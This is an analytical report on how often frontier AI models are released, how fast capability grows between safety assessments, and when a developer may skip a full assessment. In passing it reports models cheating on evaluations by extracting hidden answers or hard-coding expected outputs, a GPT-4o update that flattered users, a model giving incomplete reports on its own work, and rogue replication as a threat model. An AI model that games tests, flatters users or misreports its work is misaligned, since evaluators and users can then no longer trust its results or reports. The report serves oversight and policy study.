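| October 15, 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | 16 |
| November 24, 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 40 |
| February 5, 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| February 17, 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 |
| April 16, 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 58 |
| May 28, 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| June 9, 2026 | Fable 5 | 12 |
| June 30, 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 21 |
| July 24, 2026 | Opus 5 | 24 |
| September 1, 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 39 |
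| September 22, 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21 |
| September 28, 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| October 7, 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | 9 |
| November 9, 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 33 |

The gaps between releases range from 6 to 73 days and average 29, but they depend on what counts as a release. The table omits Mythos Preview because only selected partners got access to it. Including it would split the 58-day gap before Opus 4.7 into gaps of 49 and 9 days. Fable 5 and Opus 5 came out 45 days apart, with Sonnet 5 released between them.

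For testing, what matters is the time between full assessments. If a developer fully assessed only its top models and gave the rest a quick check, releasing smaller models would not shorten that time. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for example, were released 84 days apart. A small model can go longer without a successor, as Haiku 4.5 did for 357 days.

### How much growth fits into a gap

Suppose capability doubles every D days. Over a gap of g days, it grows by this factor:

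growth = 2^(g/D)

Fable 5 and Opus 5 were released 45 days apart. If capability doubles every 120 days, g/D is 45/120, or 0.375, and the growth factor is about 1.30. The developer's best model could therefore be about 30% more capable at the end of the gap than at the start.

The same formula gives the safety margin. If a model must not cross a capability threshold before the next test, its score today can be at most the threshold divided by the growth factor. For a factor of 1.30, that is 77% of the threshold, which leaves a margin of 23%. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps and for a faster doubling time of 89 days.

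| Gap | Growth, D = 120 | Growth, D = 89 | Highest safe score, D = 120 | Highest safe score, D = 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days (Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5) | 1.04 | 1.05 | 97% of threshold | 95% |
| 45 days (Fable 5 to Opus 5) | 1.30 | 1.42 | 77% | 70% |
| 73 days (Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6) | 1.52 | 1.77 | 66% | 57% |
| 180 days | 2.83 | 4.06 | 35% | 25% |

Over a six-day gap, a model needs almost no margin below the threshold. Over 180 days, about the six-month interval in Microsoft's policy and the EU's Code of Practice, it would have to start at roughly a third or a quarter of the threshold to stay below it.

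The formula estimates how much a developer's best model may have improved, not how the next release will compare with the last one. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5.5, released six days after Opus 5.5, as a faster, lower-cost complement to it, so Sonnet 5.5 may well be less capable.

Launch dates also understate the time a margin must cover, because staff may use the next model long before its release. In a November 2025 forecast, METR allowed 60 days for this. Adding 60 days to the 45-day gap raises the growth factor from 1.30 to 1.83 if capability doubles every 120 days, and from 1.42 to 2.27 if it doubles every 89 days.

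### Where the doubling times come from

Both doubling times come from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR has a suite of about 230 tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert, mostly by paying people to do them. It then has an AI agent attempt every task several times and fits a curve to the results. The agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is:

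chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that agents usually finish them several times faster than people.

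The 89-day figure is from January 2026, when METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and recalculated the trend. The horizon of the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023, and every 196 days since 2019. On the older set of tasks, the figure since 2024 was 109 days, so changing the tasks alone can shift the estimate considerably. The 120-day figure stands for a recent doubling time of four months, which METR considers alongside the long-run doubling time of about seven months.

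It is unclear how much of the recent acceleration will last. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024, but suggested that a one-time jump with OpenAI's o3 might explain the difference. The 89-day doubling time is probably also slightly too short. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

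The assumed doubling time makes little difference when the gap between releases is a week, but a large difference when it is six months. If capability doubled every 196 days, the long-run figure, it would grow by a factor of 1.9 in 180 days, compared with 4.1 at the fastest rate.

### Why the trend is only a rough guide

The trend follows the best models from all companies, while a single company's progress comes in uneven steps. In the 73 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic's measured horizon rose from 320 minutes to 719, a factor of 2.2, while the formula predicts between 1.5 and 1.8. METR corrected its statistics between those two measurements, so the comparison is approximate, but the rise was clearly larger than predicted. In the 104 days between METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI coding model, OpenAI's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 162, a factor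 of 1.2, while the formula predicts between 1.8 and 2.2.

Measurement error can be as large as several months of progress. METR's time horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, or 120 days of progress if horizons double every 120 days. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon falls from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public.

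A developer that allows for tests underestimating capability by a factor of two has to halve every safe score in the table. For a 45-day gap at the slower doubling time, the highest safe score falls from 77% of the threshold to 39%. For a 180-day gap at the faster doubling time, it falls to 12%. A model that scores half the threshold would have no margin for any gap, because its true capability could already be at the threshold.

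The trend is an even weaker guide to biological and cyber risk. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR (2026) warns that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those on METR's tasks, but horizons for work that requires looking at a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. The suite includes cyber tasks, but a model could improve much faster at hacking than at the other work in it. The suite does not cover laboratory biology, where a model's ability to help with a weapon may depend on one missing skill that it gains suddenly.

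Developers also rarely define capability thresholds in hours, and METR notes that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate. The margins in the table show how quickly a gap uses up a safety margin, but a developer could not copy them into a biology policy. The developer would need a growth rate from its own biology tests, and a new kind of test may have too few past results to estimate one.

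### Gains without a new release

A developer can make a model more capable after releasing it, either by training it further or by using a better method for the later stages of training. Barnett and Thiergart cite evidence that such improvements can make a model as capable as much larger ones.

Better tools and prompts can have a similar effect without further training. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes using METR's own scaffold. With the scaffold from OpenAI's product Codex, the estimate was less than an hour, although METR could not run it on exactly the same tasks. The estimates differ by a factor of at least 2.7, which is about 170 days of growth at a doubling time of 120 days. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different kind of work. An attacker who builds a scaffold for one particular kind of attack might improve the model's performance at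 that attack by as much.

A model can also do better with more computing time per task. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on each attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. More computing time therefore seems to help only up to a point, unless someone finds a better way to use it. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, an "ultra mode" that divides a job among several subagents, and R&D World reported a benchmark score of 91.9 in that mode. A developer could add such a mode to a model months after its assessment.

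Cancelling a launch does not necessarily stop progress. Between releasing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, OpenAI tested and shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and its researchers could use what they had learned from it.

These gains partly overlap with the general trend, since METR tests each new model with the best scaffold it has at the time. Multiplying the trend by all of these gains would therefore exaggerate the total. But the gains can come at any time, while a calculation from launch dates assumes steady growth.

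### Forecasting the next interval

An assessment can cover part of the gap between releases if evaluators also ask what the developer's next models could do. METR tried this with GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the evaluation a big step forward in assessing whether a new model, "or near-future models", could cause a catastrophic loss of control.

METR assessed several dangers, including sabotage by AI models inside the company that develops them. It concluded that further "incremental development" of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or to produce AI capable of rogue replication (acquiring resources and evading shutdown without human help). It counted development as incremental if the improvement was no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5 and there were no important changes in the model's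 design or in its tools and permissions.

By METR's measurements at the time, the step from o3 to GPT-5 raised the time horizon from 94 minutes to 137, a factor of about 1.5. At doubling times of 89 and 120 days, the horizon would reach that limit in 48 and 65 days respectively. METR later also recognized that defining the limit by capability is circular, because the conclusion applied to the next model only if that model turned out to be a small improvement, which nobody could know before testing it.

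For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, METR therefore forecast a fixed period of six months. It proceeded in three steps:

1. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models and of plausible horizons for the new one.
2. It projected each combination forward, as if OpenAI had already had an equally capable model inside the company 60 days earlier.
3. For each future date, it took a value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded.

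The worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR set 20 hours as a cautious upper limit and judged that even this would be too low for rogue replication or a tenfold speed-up of AI research. That speed-up would require almost full automation, since checking AI-written code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. METR had also found that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on its tasks.

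### How well the forecasts held

The August forecast held for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its horizon was only about 1.2 times GPT-5's, and METR classed it as a low-risk incremental improvement.

The November forecast is harder to judge. METR's next evaluation report on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out on June 26, 2026, about five weeks after the six months had ended. The model cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, that METR (2026) could not settle on a result:

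| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40) |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

The standard method still put OpenAI's figure below both the worst case for April and the 20-hour limit, but the other two methods put it far above both. METR considers none of the figures robust.

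METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, so its broader conclusion appears to have held. But METR based that judgment partly on the long-term trend, along with benchmark scores from OpenAI. The forecast also assumed that the trend would continue, so GPT-5.6 Sol is a weak test of it.

Other companies' models came closer to the limit. Opus 4.6 reached almost 12 hours 78 days after the November report. In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which suggests that the model was near or past that level. These results do not refute METR's forecast, which covered only OpenAI and used an older set of tasks, but they show that a worst case for one company would have been a poor guide to the whole industry.

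Barnett and Thiergart have a deeper objection to such forecasts. A safety margin works only if a weaker, measurable ability appears well before the dangerous one. They argue that the two could appear together, or so close together that a model crosses the threshold before the developer's next test, and that a new technique could cause a sudden jump in both. METR accepts that it cannot rule out a break in the trend, but it has found that agents improve fairly smoothly. Redwood Research also saw no very large jumps through August 2025, despite several much larger training runs. This record is decent evidence that progress will stay smooth over the next three months, but much weaker evidence about the next year.

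Evaluators also depend on the developer's help. METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that OpenAI had shared any tools known to improve performance drastically and that the model's abilities were consistent with the increase in training. METR did not independently verify them. If OpenAI had been about to use a much better training method, METR would have had to learn of it from OpenAI.

A forecast can also be accurate about the dangers it covers while a danger it leaves out grows. In November METR excluded misuse, including help with chemical and biological weapons. An accurate forecast of AI research and rogue replication would therefore have provided little information about whether OpenAI's next model could help a person attack a computer network. That danger led OpenAI to restrict its work on Astra the following August.

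## When may a developer skip the full assessment of a new version?

Anthropic launched 15 models in a little over 13 months, and no forecast from a single assessment could safely cover them all. Under a simple release gate, a developer that ships this often must either repeat the full assessment for each update or declare the update too small to need one. Repeating the assessment ties up specialists on versions that may hardly differ from their predecessors. Declaring the update small saves weeks, so a developer has a strong reason to do it in borderline cases.

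If a small update takes as much work to assess as a large one, a strict rule can also lead developers to save up improvements and release them together, which gives testers and the public a larger change to deal with at once. Several developers and the EU therefore allow a partial assessment. The developer compares the new version with a reference model, which has normally been through a full assessment, and repeats only some of the tests.

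### What a full assessment costs

Developers publish little about the resources their assessments require. The best public guide is the safety chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice, which describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and evaluation methods. In that time, a team has to design or adapt its tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyze the results. The chapter's suggested qualifications for evaluators include a doctorate or three years of work in a relevant field.

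The Code sets no team size, so estimating the labor means assuming one. Every signatory has to consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If four people work on each danger for 20 business days, the assessment takes 320 person-days, or about a year and a half of one person's time. This estimate excludes outside evaluators, volunteers for human trials and computing time.

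At that rate, assessing all 15 of Anthropic's launches would take 4,800 working days, roughly the annual work of 22 people. A leading developer can afford 22 salaries, but finding enough people who understand both virology and language models is harder, and waiting for them to finish is harder still. Each assessment takes 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, and Anthropic's launches came 29 days apart on average, so its evaluators would finish one assessment just before the next began. In September 2026, when the company launched three models within four weeks, it would have needed separate teams to assess them.

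Actual assessments vary widely around this figure, from the few days OpenAI needed before its first warning about Astra to the weeks a laboratory trial can take. Repeat assessments should take less work than first ones, because the tests already exist and the Code lets a developer reuse whatever is still valid. But even an incremental update can produce a lot of material. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.8* puts that model's system card at 244 pages.

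### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The second appendix to the Code's safety chapter has the most detailed rule on comparison. It lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The developer has to justify this separately for each danger, so a model might qualify on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

A reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must have undergone a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. Second, the developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. Under the Code, developers count as knowing enough about their own models, but for another company's model they need all the information that a full assessment would require, including the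 weights. Third, there must be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

There is an exception for older models: one on sale in the EU by early July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard. The exception matters less each year, since a new frontier model will easily outscore anything from that period and so cannot use it as a reference.

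The new model then has to pass a comparison with the reference:

1. After working through the risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
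3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, tools and permissions, or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

The developer must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

The third condition does the most to prevent abuse of the exemption. A version could match its reference on every benchmark and still fail this condition because the developer had connected it to new tools, weakened its refusals or found it more inclined to deceive. But the condition covers only differences the developer knows about, and a developer that runs few tests won't find many.

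The developer of a qualifying model can skip only part of the assessment. It does not have to use independent outside evaluators, give outside researchers free access after release to study the danger concerned, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every danger the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update. It must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office, so officials can check the argument even though the public may never see it.

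A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, illustrates the clause with a developer that trains large, medium and small models together, as Anthropic might with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do specifically for them. This is probably the best use of the clause, because the smaller models come from the same methods at the same time and the developer has good reason to expect them to be weaker.

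The clause is less convincing when a reference model turns out to be unsafe, because the developer can keep relying on the comparison for a long time. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Customers could go on using the new model during that time, unless the developer had another reason to withdraw it.

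### Comparing a model with a rival's

G42, the Emirati technology company, presumes that its model is below a capability threshold if the model does worse on relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that evaluators have found to be clearly below that threshold. This rule is part of a safety framework that G42 developed with METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit.

The presumption makes sense for a company some way behind the leaders. If a much stronger model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, a weaker general-purpose model probably can't either, and repeating the trial would waste virologists' time. But the presumption is less reliable when the benchmarks don't closely match the danger, and a general benchmark can miss specialized training. A company could train a mediocre model on a large collection of laboratory protocols, and that model might write worse code than its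 rival but give better advice on growing viruses.

G42 also has to trust the rival's assessment, usually without seeing the model's weights or knowing how hard the evaluators tried to bring out its abilities. Under the EU Code, this lack of information would normally disqualify the model as a reference. Fewer of the most capable models are now suitable, because a reference model can't have crossed a threshold and its developer must be able to place it confidently below one.

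METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies behind the frontier, is stricter. A company using it can rely on low-cost evaluations only while its models are less capable overall than the frontier models of a fixed date, such as early 2024. The company's models must also score substantially lower than those frontier models and human experts on inexpensive tests related to specific hazards. Because the date is fixed, the standard doesn't rise when competitors release better models, and requiring substantially lower scores provides a margin that G42's presumption lacks.

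### What Anthropic tested on Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic gave an unusually clear example of a reduced assessment in August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1 less than three months after Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) states that the new model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4 under the policy then in force, and that the company was therefore not required to run further tests. The blog post *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* points out that this made the whole addendum optional.

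Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, but left out trials with human participants, attacks by expert testers and other work that needed people. It skipped one of its two suites of AI research tasks and its survey of how staff used the model, and it arranged no new tests by government partners. It also gave low priority to tests on which earlier models had scored too well for the results to be informative.

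| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Creative biology questions | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| First long virology task | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| AI research task on reinforcement learning, best score | 0.625 | 0.425 |
| Speed-up achieved in a hard code optimization task | 72.65 times | 58.47 times |
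| Harmless responses to prohibited requests | 97.27% | 98.76% |

The results fit Anthropic's description of an incremental update. Opus 4.1 did slightly better on hacking and software tasks and worse on several AI research tasks. The tests also covered the model's behavior. An AI auditor generated 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, many of them extreme, and found Opus 4.1 about 25% less likely to cooperate with flagrant misuse. Anthropic thought the new model might be somewhat more likely to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by writing code that outputs the expected answer without solving the problem.

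The case for skipping the full assessment was stronger because Anthropic had already placed Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections as a precaution and kept Opus 4.1 under the same ones. The tests therefore only had to show that the new model was still well below the next level. If Opus 4 had been on sale with weak safeguards and just under a threshold, two extra hacking challenges would have deserved much more attention.

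However, the addendum gives no figure for effective compute, the main measure in the rule Anthropic used to skip the full assessment, so readers have to accept Anthropic's statement that it grew less than fourfold. The missing human trials also matter more than the size of the update suggests, because a model that explains laboratory work a little more clearly might help a novice in ways that automated questions do not measure.

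Another weakness of the comparison, which Anthropic discovered itself, was that some of the earlier results were wrong. The original system card for Opus 4 reported that the model cheated 5% of the time on a set of impossible coding tasks when the instructions forbade it. The correct figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 cheated 18% of the time, which was about the same as Opus 4 but would have looked more than three times as bad against the wrong figure. Anthropic also corrected errors in the earlier results of a test on evading the safety screening of DNA orders. Any mistake in the reference model's assessment makes the comparison less reliable, so a developer should rerun the tests on both models side by side if it can.

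Under the EU clause, Opus 4 would have met the date condition for a reference model, since it was on sale before July 2025. The benchmark condition would have been harder to meet because Opus 4.1 scored higher on some benchmarks. Anthropic would have had to show that the differences were within the margin of error or too minor to increase the risk. If a modest update like this one needs the exception for minor increases, most updates that customers would pay for will need it too.

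### Comparisons with a stronger model in 2026

Anthropic has since compared new models with the strongest model it has assessed instead of with their immediate predecessors. When it released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it concluded that the model did not advance the frontier of capability beyond Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Opus 4.8* treats this conclusion as unsurprising, since Mythos was well ahead in cyber capability. Opus 4.8 was still somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of the cyber evaluations when both ran without safeguards.

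The comparison is much stronger evidence about the models' abilities than about their risk. Only a small group of partners could use Mythos Preview, while anyone could buy access to Opus 4.8, and a weaker model can be more dangerous in practice if many more people can use it. Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low therefore also relied on its safeguards, as the company stated. The EU Code lists a model's release strategy and number of users as possible sources of risk, so a developer using the "similarly safe or safer" clause could hardly ignore the difference in access.

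Two months later, Anthropic had a better reference model in Claude Fable 5, which was already available to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the new model as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk and found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. But the overall comparison is weak evidence, because a model can be less capable on average and still more capable at one dangerous task, and the EU clause does not allow a low score in mathematics to offset a high score in hacking.

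In both cases Anthropic used the comparison to reach a conclusion about risk, not to avoid testing. It evaluated Opus 4.8 for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, and added cyber benchmarks it had not used in a system card before. This is much better practice than only comparing two general scores.

OpenAI also did more than a quick check of a 2026 update, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company could have described the model as a minor version, since it behaved so much like GPT-6 Astra, but it published a system card with chapters on each of the main dangerous capabilities. The fuller testing was useful because it also showed that the new model's reports on its own work were less complete than GPT-6 Astra's.

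### GPT-4.1 and the missing safety report

OpenAI had been much less thorough with GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson gave two reasons for this, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. One was the Preparedness Framework's test of whether a model has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. The other was a 2023 statement that OpenAI would prioritize safety testing for models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier.

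The second ground is weaker than G42's presumption because OpenAI's 2023 wording requires only that a stronger model exist, whereas G42 also requires that evaluators have found the stronger outside model to be safe. If several companies applied OpenAI's wording, all but the one with the strongest model could cite a competitor's stronger model and skip testing.

OpenAI could have made a better argument by comparing GPT-4.1 with o3, a more powerful reasoning model it released the same month. OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found o3 below the High threshold in all three areas the company tracked. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 in each of those areas, it was probably below High too. OpenAI could have set this out in a page or two, with both models' scores, so that outsiders could check it.

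Critics objected to the omission for different reasons. SplxAI, which sells security testing, built a chatbot that gave financial advice and tested GPT-4.1 and the older GPT-4o in more than 1,000 simulated conversations. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. The testers needed four or five hours to write instructions that worked well for GPT-4.1. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, said it made little sense to exempt a model that OpenAI was advertising as a sort of successor to GPT-4o, since many businesses would switch to it.

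Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, but said OpenAI should have been clearer about dropping an earlier commitment to test them. His criticism is more damaging than SplxAI's results, because customers and researchers cannot judge an exemption if they learn of it only when a journalist asks. SplxAI's results concern whether a chatbot obeys its instructions, and don't show whether GPT-4.1 could help build a weapon.

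OpenAI published some safety scores a month later, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a website for its safety results. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reports that the model scored 0.96 at resisting human testers' attempts to get around its rules but only 0.23 on an academic test of the same kind, lower than o3 and GPT-4o mini. The scores were useful to customers, but they measured safeguards and accuracy, not dangerous capabilities. GPT-4.1 had outscored GPT-4o by 21.4 percentage points on a software benchmark, a large gain for a model that OpenAI considered exempt.

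OpenAI's automated tests offered a middle course. For models that the framework covers, staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Publishing a short version of that report would have taken little work and answered most of the criticism.

### Google's smaller models

Google's Flash models are smaller, cheaper members of its Gemini family, so they might seem suited to a lighter assessment. In April 2025 TechCrunch reported that Google had made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available without a model card, Google's shorter equivalent of a system card. Its most recent model card, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, was more than a year old. Google said that safety remained a top priority and that it planned to publish more documentation, including for 2.0 Flash. Google may still have tested the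 model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had no way to check.

Comparison with an older, larger model would not have justified skipping the assessment in any case, because Google had said when it introduced 2.0 Flash that the model outperformed 1.5 Pro on important benchmarks. A small model of a new generation can be stronger than a large model of the last one, so "Flash" or "mini" in a name is a poor reason to skip an assessment. The decision should depend on whether the developer has assessed a model that is at least as capable in every dangerous field.

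Google DeepMind's rule on later versions, which is based on new capabilities and material increases in performance, could catch a case like this if the company applied it to the whole model family. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also provides for detecting dangerous levels of capability throughout a model's life. Under either approach, a Flash model would be an easy case for skipping the full assessment if it performed worse than a fully assessed Pro model of the same generation and had the same tools and safeguards.

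### The update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The change had seemed too small to announce. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said. It endorsed bad ideas, encouraged anger and reinforced people's doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

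OpenAI said on May 2 that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check.

Before its release, the update scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch didn't include one for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update because of the favorable results and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat behavior problems as reasons to stop a launch, even without precise measurements, and to announce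 even subtle updates.

A full dangerous capability assessment would probably not have caught the fault either. GPT-4o had not become better at biology or hacking, so a comparison with the previous version would have correctly found no important increase in capability. Its propensity had changed instead. A developer that skips tests because capability has not increased has no reason to assume that behavior is unchanged. The third condition of the EU clause does cover propensities, but OpenAI could have met it in good faith before the launch, because the condition concerns only known differences and nobody had measured this one.

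OpenAI's only warning was the unease of testers who had used the model. A lighter assessment usually drops this kind of testing. Anthropic's reduced assessment of Opus 4.1 had no expert testing sessions, though researchers did read some of the simulated conversations. Having a few experienced people use each new version for a day or two would take very little work compared with a 20-day assessment. But it would help only if the developer were willing to delay a launch because of their impressions.

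OpenAI has since added tests for related problems. When it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card with updated safety scores. By then, its standard pre-launch checks included tests of how a model responds to users who show signs of delusions or mania, and whether it encourages unhealthy emotional dependence. These tests can find known kinds of faults, but a future update may still change the model's behavior in a way nobody has thought to test.

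## How can a new version be shown to be no more capable than a tested one?

The rules that accept a comparison with an earlier model describe the permitted difference in words such as "negligible" and "material", but a developer needs a number to prove its case. It has to fix a margin d in advance, then show that the new version exceeds the reference model by less than d on every relevant risk.

The margin is needed because no finite test can show that two models are exactly equal. A developer that chose the margin after seeing a gain of 6 points could easily decide that anything under 7 was immaterial.

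### Choosing the margin

Medical researchers test claims of this kind with non-inferiority trials, which check whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. Doctors may accept a small loss of benefit if the new drug has fewer side effects or is easier to take, as Schumi and Wittes explain in *Through the looking glass* (2011).

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for drug companies, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), distinguishes two margins for how much less effective a new drug may be than an old one. The larger is the old drug's entire known effect, since a new drug that lost all of it would be useless. The smaller, which companies usually have to meet, is the most of that effect that doctors would accept losing.

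For a model, the larger margin corresponds to the distance between the reference model's score and the capability threshold. The developer should set d well below that distance, to leave room for growth and measurement error. Suppose experts place the threshold at 70% of a set of tasks. If d is 5 points, it takes up a sixth of the distance when the reference model solves 40% of the tasks, but five-sixths when it solves 64%.

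The margin should depend on how much extra ability would be dangerous. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares AI decision methods, instead bases its margin on how finely the test can measure. That is reasonable for ranking software, but for dangerous capabilities it would give the largest margin to the developer with the smallest test.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

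In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that the two models are equally capable and look for evidence against this. If the evidence is too weak, they call the difference "not significant". Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that this can happen either because there is no meaningful difference or because the test was too small or too noisy to detect one.

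Suppose a developer gives both models 20 hacking tasks. The old model solves 8 and the new one solves 12, a gain of 20 percentage points. This difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A developer that treated "not significant" as "no more capable" could therefore get the answer it wanted by running fewer tasks.

The mistake is common in medicine. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a review of 88 medical reports on equivalence from the 1990s found that 59 had claimed equivalence after an ordinary test failed to find a difference. AI developers make a similar mistake. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, which takes up less memory, performs about as well as the original, and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh calls the claims unsupported by the evidence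 presented with them, but does not call any of them false.

Anthropic's reduced assessment of Claude Opus 4.1 shows how little a small test can rule out. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, and Opus 4 solved 16. Treated as separate samples, these results are compatible with a true gain of about 25 percentage points. Even in the most favorable case, in which Opus 4.1 solved the same 16 challenges and two more, the data could not rule out a gain of about 12 points. Thirty-five challenges were too few to show that any gain was under 5 points, though Anthropic also based its decision on other evidence.

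### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption. The developer assumes that the new model's excess is at least d and rejects this only if the results are good enough. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the tasks, the margin and the confidence level, and write them down.
2. Run both models and subtract the old score from the new one.
3. Calculate the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves that difference.
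4. Add 1.645 standard errors to the difference. This gives the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound.
5. Accept the claim only if the upper bound is below d.

If the new model's true excess were exactly d, it would pass by luck about one time in 20, and less often if the excess were larger. Small tests now make it harder for the developer to pass, because fewer tasks mean a larger standard error and a higher upper bound.

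Applying the method to AI models reverses its direction, because a drug company worries that its new product is worse than the old one, while a safety team worries that its new model is more capable. The FDA guidance also covers only whether drugs work and explicitly excludes their safety. AI developers can use the same logic and arithmetic, but they have to justify the margin themselves.

They might also want a stricter confidence level. EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, recommends a one-sided 97.5% bound, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and halves the risk of passing by chance. The example below uses 95%.

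### A worked example

A developer sets d at 5 percentage points and gives both models the same 200 tasks. The old model solves 80 (40%) and the new one solves 84 (42%), a difference of 2 points. This difference is not statistically significant in an ordinary test.

If the developer treats the results as two separate samples, the standard error is:

√(0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.42 × 0.58/200) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

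The upper bound is 2 + 1.645 × 4.9, or about 10.1 points. The claim fails because the new model could plausibly be better by twice the permitted margin.

The developer can do better by comparing the models task by task. Suppose both solve 68 tasks and both fail 104. The new model alone solves 16 (8%), and the old model alone solves 12 (6%). Only the tasks on which they disagree add to the uncertainty, so the standard error is:

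√((0.08 + 0.06 – 0.02²)/200) = 0.026, or 2.6 points

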